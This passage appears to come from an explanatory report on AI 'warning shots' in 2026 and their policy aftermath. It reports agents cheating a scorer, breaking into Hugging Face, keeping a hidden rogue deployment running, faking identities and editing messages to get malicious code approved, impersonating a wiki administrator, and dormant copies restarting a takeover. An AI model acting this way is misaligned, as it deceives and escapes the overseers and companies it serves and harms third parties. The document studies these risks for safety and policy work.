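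On 30 August, she added an explanation after readers asked what she meant. Another jump of the same size, she argued, could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. She thought leading models would probably be capable of setting one up within six months. The hidden agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring as the company handed more of its work to AI. If governments and armies depended on the same systems, the agents might eventually be able to seize power by force. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to set up the hidden deployment.

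The 50 per cent is also an impression of distance rather than a probability, and the distance depends on what one measures. Since the earlier cases, the agents had become far more numerous, cooperated far more and worked on much longer projects. Their aims had changed much less, since they were still trying to get a good score. But cheating could still lead to an attempt to take control, and the July agents had already tried to interfere with the scorer. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying very hard to stay hidden or plan for the long term, but she thinks they easily could have if their target had been human investigators.

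Others put more weight on how poorly OpenAI had isolated its test. One reader of Cotra's post asked why the company hadn't run it on computers with no connection to the internet or to one another. The software developer Willison (2026) called the event an "accidental cyberattack". OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their work. It also reports that when it repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

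Those results come from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they give good reason not to assume that an ordinary chatbot would behave like the July agents. Weak containment also explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. They harmed Hugging Face because they wanted to cheat and had a connection that let them reach it, so either protection would have prevented the harm if it had held. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, adds that companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AIs can do.

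In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the journalist Glyn Moody objects to the word "rogue" as a misleading comparison with people that makes for good headlines and hides more important issues. The word does suggest a rebel with a cause of its own, which goes beyond the evidence here. It can also distract from OpenAI's responsibility for setting the impossible tasks, turning off the filters and restarting the tests two days after finding a break-in. But whatever word we use, these agents carried out plans that nobody had given them.

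### Other incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards off. According to the institute's report, which Techdirt quotes, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers and invented several identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also sent files to real people to try to get them to run the code.

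This resembles a small version of the 2022 scenario by Shah and colleagues, in which an AI bribes people to approve whatever code it submits. The institute reported that no harm resulted, and in October it published the results of replaying the situation. The model was no less likely to attack when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may partly be a response to the test.

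In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models entered the systems of three organisations.

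OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. In May, they began making some edits under an administrator's name, in one case by opening an account whose name differed from the administrator's by a single look-alike letter. Techdirt notes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. A list of incidents compiled at the end of August would have missed both the wiki and the Medicare breach, although both had begun by the end of June.

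### Two ways of counting

The most systematic public count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. For *Scheming in the wild*, its researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X that mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap AI model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored each remaining post up to 9 for how convincingly it showed scheming or related behaviour. After merging reports of the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5, from the five months between October 2025 and March 2026.

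Most of these incidents were minor or uncertain. About three-quarters received the lowest qualifying score, only one received an 8, and none received a 9. In the incident that scored an 8, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post to shame him. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

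The Observatory counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so growing discussion of AI doesn't explain the whole increase. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported over 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. July's count was about the same as the 319 of February and March, so the monthly number must have fallen in between, unless the Observatory has changed its method. The count may depend heavily on which new product people are trying out and complaining about.

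The method can find only what a user notices and posts on X with an image or link. It misses incidents inside companies, so it couldn't have picked up the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. Some screenshots may also be fake or misleading, although the researchers tried to filter these out. The count also doesn't show how common misbehaviour is. More than a billion people use AI, so 698 incidents could reflect a tiny rate of misbehaviour, or a higher one that users rarely spot.

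The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database is far more selective. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) puts the database's total at 30 incidents since 2022, fewer than the Observatory found in an average week. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. Most had visible consequences, so the database probably captures a larger share of serious incidents than of trivial ones. It would still miss incidents that companies did not disclose.

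Companies may be leaving many incidents undisclosed. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models in September. Both public counts are far lower, though many of these episodes may be trivial, and one event may account for a large number of them.

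### What a count of zero can show

None of these incidents is a known takeover attempt. That can put an upper limit on the rate of attempts, though it doesn't prove the rate is zero. Suppose each incident independently has a chance p of being a takeover attempt. The chance of seeing no attempts in n incidents is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often treat a value of p as too high if it would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n when n is large, or about 0.4 per cent for the Observatory's 698 incidents.

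This calculation optimistically assumes that the researchers would have recognised any takeover attempt among the incidents. If they would have recognised only one in ten, the limit rises to about 4 per cent. The limit also applies only to incidents of the kind people post on X.

The incidents also aren't independent, because many of them involve copies of the same few models. The 1,200 agents on the message board weren't 1,200 separate tests of whether AIs seek control of humanity, since most of them had the same training and each could read what the others wrote. If we count models instead of incidents, there is less evidence. Suppose people had watched 30 unrelated models closely enough to notice any inclination to attempt a takeover, and had found none. Up to about 10 per cent of such models could still have that inclination.

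Hidden schemers are a deeper problem, because we should expect a clean record both from a model that doesn't scheme and from a schemer that is waiting for a good opportunity. How reassuring the record is depends almost entirely on how impatient we expect schemers to be. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that today's models are schemers at 25 per cent. If schemers had a 50 per cent chance of giving themselves away in a visible attempt by now, the lack of one should lower the estimate to about 14 per cent (0.125/0.875). If schemers are patient and that chance was only 5 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 24 per cent.

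The record is even weaker evidence of how more capable models would behave. An AI that needs a 20 per cent chance of success before it will attempt a takeover won't try at 1 per cent, however often people observe it, but it might at 25 per cent. METR judged early in 2026 that agents couldn't yet keep a rogue deployment running against a determined company, which suggests that their chances of taking over the world were very poor. Their restraint might have come from good values or from a lack of opportunity.

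Models have also become more capable since the July attack. Mawson reports that OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model after tests suggested that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for hacking ability. A limit calculated from incidents in the winter of 2025–26 doesn't apply to a model with those abilities.

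The small incidents are more useful as evidence about the separate parts of a takeover attempt. They show that some AIs will knowingly break into a company's servers for a minor goal, that hundreds of copies of a model can organise themselves, and that a developer can take more than a week to notice. Each of these makes it easier to imagine an attempt that gets far enough to do serious harm. But we can't use the incidents to calculate what share of takeover attempts would end in serious but recoverable harm, because no takeover attempts are known.

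## How a failed attempt would change later risk

A risk estimate should include both the serious harm that a failed takeover attempt causes and any change the attempt makes to the chance that a later AI succeeds.

Suppose an attempt fails after killing a million people, and the chance of a later successful takeover would be 10 per cent if people carried on as before. A good response might halve that chance to 5 per cent. If people draw the wrong lesson, perhaps by replacing a faulty firewall and then deploying the same model again, the chance stays at 10 per cent. It could also rise, perhaps to 15 per cent, if an army that feared a second attempt hurriedly put an untested AI in charge of its defences.

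Nobody would know beforehand how people would respond to a failed attempt. If the risk of a successful takeover started at 10 per cent, and people had a 40 per cent chance of halving it, a 40 per cent chance of leaving it unchanged and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 15 per cent, it would fall to 9 per cent on average. If a successful takeover would kill all eight billion people, that reduction would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation, 80 times the million killed in the failed attempt. This doesn't make such a disaster desirable, because the deaths would be certain even if the response turned out badly, and people could take many of the same precautions without a disaster.

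The benefit also depends on a failure occurring. In the illustrative tree of outcomes, a bounded disaster had a 2 per cent chance. If every such disaster reduced later risk by five percentage points, total risk would fall by only 0.1 percentage points (2% × 5).

A failed attempt is also evidence of how dangerous AIs already were. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the leading AIs are schemers. She puts the chance of a takeover at 40 per cent if they are and zero if they aren't, so her overall estimate is 10 per cent. A failed attempt then convinces her that they are schemers, which raises her estimate to 40 per cent, and a good response halves it to 20 per cent. Her estimate is now twice what it was before the attempt, even though the response helped. Comparing estimates from before and after an attempt therefore can't show how well people responded.

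This may help to explain a result from a study by the forecasting psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. People who were sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise it only to 0.25 per cent after a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1 per cent after a finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They may have thought that the damaging incidents would teach them little, or expected a strong public reaction to offset most of what they learned.

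### Strong and weak warning shots

A strong warning shot is a failed attempt by an AI to take over the world, while a weak one is lesser misbehaviour, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs. The distinction comes from an online discussion in which one commenter compared an AI takeover to a mutiny and a sceptic replied that AIs would misbehave in smaller ways first.

Both expected weak warning shots, but they disagreed about how much these would help. The commenter thought a weak one would make governments and AI companies only moderately more careful, whereas a failed takeover would make them much more careful. If so, weak warnings won't change the overall risk much, and the strong ones that could change it may never happen. The sceptic thought a lesser incident could also make people much more careful, unless they were already very careful.

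The sceptic ranked possible incidents by seriousness. The mildest kind had already happened. A robot hand, for instance, had learned to appear to grasp a ball by moving in front of it, and people had reacted with little more than "well of course that happened". The sceptic saw a 90 per cent chance of more serious incidents comparable to crimes, such as an AI running a Ponzi scheme that its designers wouldn't have approved.

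The attack on Hugging Face belongs at about that level. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers loss of control to AI the world's most pressing problem, notes that the agents' actions would have been a serious felony if a human had done them. Hubinger uses a stricter definition, counting an event as a warning shot for a problem only if that problem leads a deployed model to do obvious harm in the real world. The attack is a borderline case under this definition because the models broke into a real company while OpenAI was still testing them.

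A warning also helps only if it comes while people can still act on it. One AI researcher, asked what would change their mind about the danger, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. That might be too late, because hospitals, armies and power companies might already depend on the AI and be unable to switch it off even if they recognised the warning.

### Why failures now look likelier, and harder to interpret

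Earlier writers on AI risk, especially Bostrom and Yudkowsky, often assumed that a dangerous AI would seem safe until it was sure to win. People would then get no warning shot and would have to do all the safety work in advance.

That assumption looks weaker now, because companies replace their models so often that a model might act too soon, and models' abilities are so uneven that one might misjudge its chances. But neither of these makes a failed attempt probable.

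A visible failure would make it easier for governments to act. Many are reluctant to regulate a danger that exists only in theory, but they are used to responding to accidents. But if the failure had several plausible explanations, they might respond to the wrong one.

After METR published its findings on the July attack, some commentators argued that the attack should not have surprised anyone, because persistent agents with impossible tasks will naturally look for ways to cheat. If they are right, similar attacks are likely wherever companies give capable agents hard tasks and weak containment.

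The explanation people accept also determines what they fix. If they blame the test environment, they will isolate the next test better, but if they blame the way OpenAI trained the models, they will have to change the training, which is slower and less certain to work. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, expects AI companies to patch such problems without fixing the underlying cause. A company that trains away only the misbehaviour its monitors catch may end up with a model that misbehaves in ways the monitors can't detect, and the company might then get no further warning before a serious attempt.

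Governments and companies could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what would count as a warning and what they would do about it. For example, they might agree to suspend a model if it copied its own weights out of the company. Such a rule is easier to agree on before anyone knows whose model will break it. But people who expect a warning to help their cause may exaggerate weak evidence or stage an incident, and each false alarm makes the next real warning less credible.

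### Could safety measures make things worse?

Preventing small failures may only postpone failure until AIs are powerful enough to do far more harm. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this worry into an argument against safety measures. They offer it as a puzzle whose reasoning looks sound but whose conclusion is very hard to believe.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her from falling eventually, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. You shouldn't give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

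1. A safety failure is certain to happen. The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. If we adopt safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution, because some, such as sterilising a scalpel or locking your front door, don't make the threat more powerful.

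Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if the potential damage has no limit, safety must become almost perfect, yet it always depends on fallible people to write the code and enforce the rules. They compare improving safety to playing darts, where hitting the innermost tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas causing damage needs no such accuracy. Powerful AIs could help with safety, but even if they made it keep pace with the danger on average, it might fall behind for long enough to allow a disaster.

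Another response, which challenges the second premise, is to make failures less harmful, like putting a net under the climber. The paper replies that such measures have the same weaknesses as other safety measures and may also delay the first failure, and that damage is often harder to undo than to cause. It accepts that some measures might still be worthwhile. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber go higher but would also give her something to grab as she fell.

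Others object that the argument looks only at the first failure. People might learn more from a big failure than from a small one, as a climber would learn more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. The paper replies that the same reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that the same fallible people have to put any lessons into practice. The benefits of powerful AI might also outweigh a final disaster, but the paper treats this as too speculative to rely on.

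The paper treats one version of this objection as more difficult. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is plainly right, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. The paper answers that with AI the later disasters may not be inevitable, since the destruction of the village might frighten people into protecting the town. It accepts that the calculation then becomes complicated.

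This reply makes the argument depend on how well people respond to warning shots. Suppose that without safety measures, an early failure kills a million people. Let c be the chance that people then respond well enough to prevent a later failure that would kill eight billion. With safety measures there is no early failure, and the measures have a chance s of preventing the later one. The expected deaths are

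without safety measures: 1 million + (1 − c) × 8 billion

with safety measures: (1 − s) × 8 billion

Safety measures therefore save lives on average if s is greater than c − 0.000125. In practice, this means they save lives if they are more likely than an early disaster to prevent the large failure. If c is 20 per cent and s is 30 per cent, the expected deaths are about 6.4 billion without safety measures and 5.6 billion with them.

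Under the first premise, however, failure is certain whatever anyone does. With safety measures in place, the first failure is the large one, so s is zero. Even a 1 per cent chance of learning from an early disaster would then make safety measures harmful. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise, and few forecasters seem to be that certain of failure. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave only a 62 per cent chance that AI causes even a much smaller disaster by 2050.

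The value of c is also uncertain, because an early failure might be too mild to change much. Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that a large first failure would end AI development permanently but a small one would not. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

### How AI companies responded to the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face is one example of how people respond to a weak warning shot. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the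 technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

The signatories wanted government help because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other. A company might be willing to slow down only if it could check that the others were doing the same.

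The attack's influence on the letter is hard to judge. The signatories were mainly concerned about AI that designs its own successors, and Anthropic had published a warning about that in June, before the attack. The letter might have appeared without the attack, perhaps with fewer names.

Some people in the industry called for stronger action as the summer went on. Amodei had earlier written that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. On 12 September, according to 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed.

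Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that OpenAI also announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring in late August. The company said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Such a pause is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than signing a letter.

OpenAI's caution had limits, though. On 3 September, about a week after giving its full account of the attack, it released GPT-6 Astra. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reports that the model was much more capable than its predecessors but harder to monitor. Better monitoring may reduce the risk from a given model, but a company can offset that reduction by releasing a model that is harder to monitor.

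Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no company had a robust solution, and that the right response was to act as if the attack had happened to Anthropic. But some investors complained that the leading companies were talking about a slowdown to win regulations that would protect them from competition. In late August, more than 100 companies signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but it didn't bind them to do anything.

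### How governments responded

American politicians reacted quickly to OpenAI's disclosure. A House bill made public two days later would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, members of the House introduced another bill, on security standards for AI agents, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced one that would ban superintelligent AI. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI a week later.

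Agreeing on a law proved much harder. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September, when President Trump still opposed regulation. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said, "These are our warning shots." Several senators worried that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this, because a government that restricts the internet and social media so tightly seems unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) also reports a dispute over who should pay for the damage AI agents do. Criminal law often requires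 proof that somebody intended the harm, which is difficult if an agent acted without instructions. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed strict liability when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would have to pay even if it had been careful. This would give companies a reason to prevent such incidents, but it might also give them a reason to hide any that happen.

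By early December, Congress had stronger proposals before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The White House's SI Force had also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

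Some of this might have happened without the attack. The Trump administration had been restricting the release of advanced models since about the end of May, well before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. Models also became more capable throughout the year, and other incidents came to light. No one can observe how 2026 would have gone without the attack, so its effect is hard to separate from these other causes.

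The response doesn't perfectly fit either side of the dispute about weak warnings. Although the attack physically harmed nobody, it coincided with an expensive pause, unusual agreement among rival companies and three bills that would have seemed extreme a year earlier. But four and a half months after the disclosure, the bills were still proposals, and companies had released more capable models. If a weak warning reduces later risk mainly by leading to binding rules, most of that reduction had yet to happen.

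### Warning levels and exercises

People can also prepare to limit the harm during an attempt, which requires recognising it early. In a February 2026 report, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed six warning levels based on seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour.

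| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No worrying behaviour in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Worrying behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different uses, or two or more of the behaviours in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
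| 5 | Broken controls and large-scale harm that people have few ways to contain |

In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put that summer's incidents at level 2, which looks low by the institute's own criteria. In the case where an agent invented identities to get malicious code approved, the institute found three of the behaviours: deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission. Its criteria list two such behaviours in the same system as a sign of level 3, and three in a single case as a sign of level 4. They don't make clear whether a case must show every sign of level 4 or just one, so two careful readers could disagree about the same event and, in an emergency, might lose hours arguing about it.

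The institute also acknowledges that by level 4, companies may already have deployed the dangerous systems widely, and that those systems may act faster than people can respond. It adds that the levels describe an AI's behaviour but don't establish its motive, so a high level wouldn't prove that a takeover attempt was under way.

Emergency exercises suggest that officials would struggle even with a good scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one held in Washington in April 2025. Players represented US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. They then learned of signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and a possible Chinese breakthrough in artificial general intelligence.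 One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. The institute ran another exercise in June 2025 and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AIs could do.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players representing governments had no independent way to judge how dangerous a model was, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that they had governed it badly and accepting the harm of acting against a strategic asset. Players in an exercise know that nobody will die, so real officials might be more cautious or more drastic. But the lack of independent information would be just as great a problem in a real emergency. External auditors could help if they had enough access.

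### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

Gruetzemacher points out that emergency plans are useful only when people can still regain control, even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices. If recovery would be impossible, people have to prevent the situation, or change the world beforehand so that recovery becomes possible.

For recoverable cases, the same paper sorts measures for containing an AI into three classes by how disruptive they are. The aim is to deprive the AI of something it needs to operate, such as computers, network connections or electricity. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, class 1 measures might cut networks or close whole groups of data centres, and class 2 measures shut down power and production on a large scale. Class 1 measures may fail against an AI that has already spread to ordinary people's devices, which is one reason to act early.

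If dormant copies of the AI survive, a failed attempt could leave them better prepared for the next one. In Gruetzemacher's example, a hidden program monitors the news to determine when to restart the AI, which by then has information about how its first attempt went wrong. People would then have suffered the first disaster without the reduction in risk that a good response might have brought. They could avoid this by keeping networks disconnected or replacing the affected equipment, but both would be extremely expensive, and after months of apparent calm many people would want their internet back.

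Much of the preparation can happen before any attempt. Gruetzemacher recommends building robots and other autonomous machines whose hardware obeys only orders carrying a cryptographic code that people control, and giving power stations physical shut-off switches that no software can override. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent AI couldn't get around, so people wouldn't have to outwit it. Reserves of food and medicine would also help, because officials are more likely to order a long power cut in time if they know that people can survive it.

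Such defences might also discourage an AI from trying. An AI that would attempt a takeover only with at least a 20 per cent chance of success would try if it put its chance at 30 per cent, but not if better defences had reduced that to 15. An AI facing retirement might need only a 1 per cent chance and try anyway, but its attempt would now fail 85 per cent of the time instead of 70. Better defences could therefore reduce successful takeovers while making failures a larger share of the remaining attempts. Whether those failures were disasters would depend partly on how well hospitals, banks and utilities had protected themselves.

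Some of that protection is cheap. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI had pointed a human attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment, then rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette added that many small and medium-sized utilities in the US still lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly.
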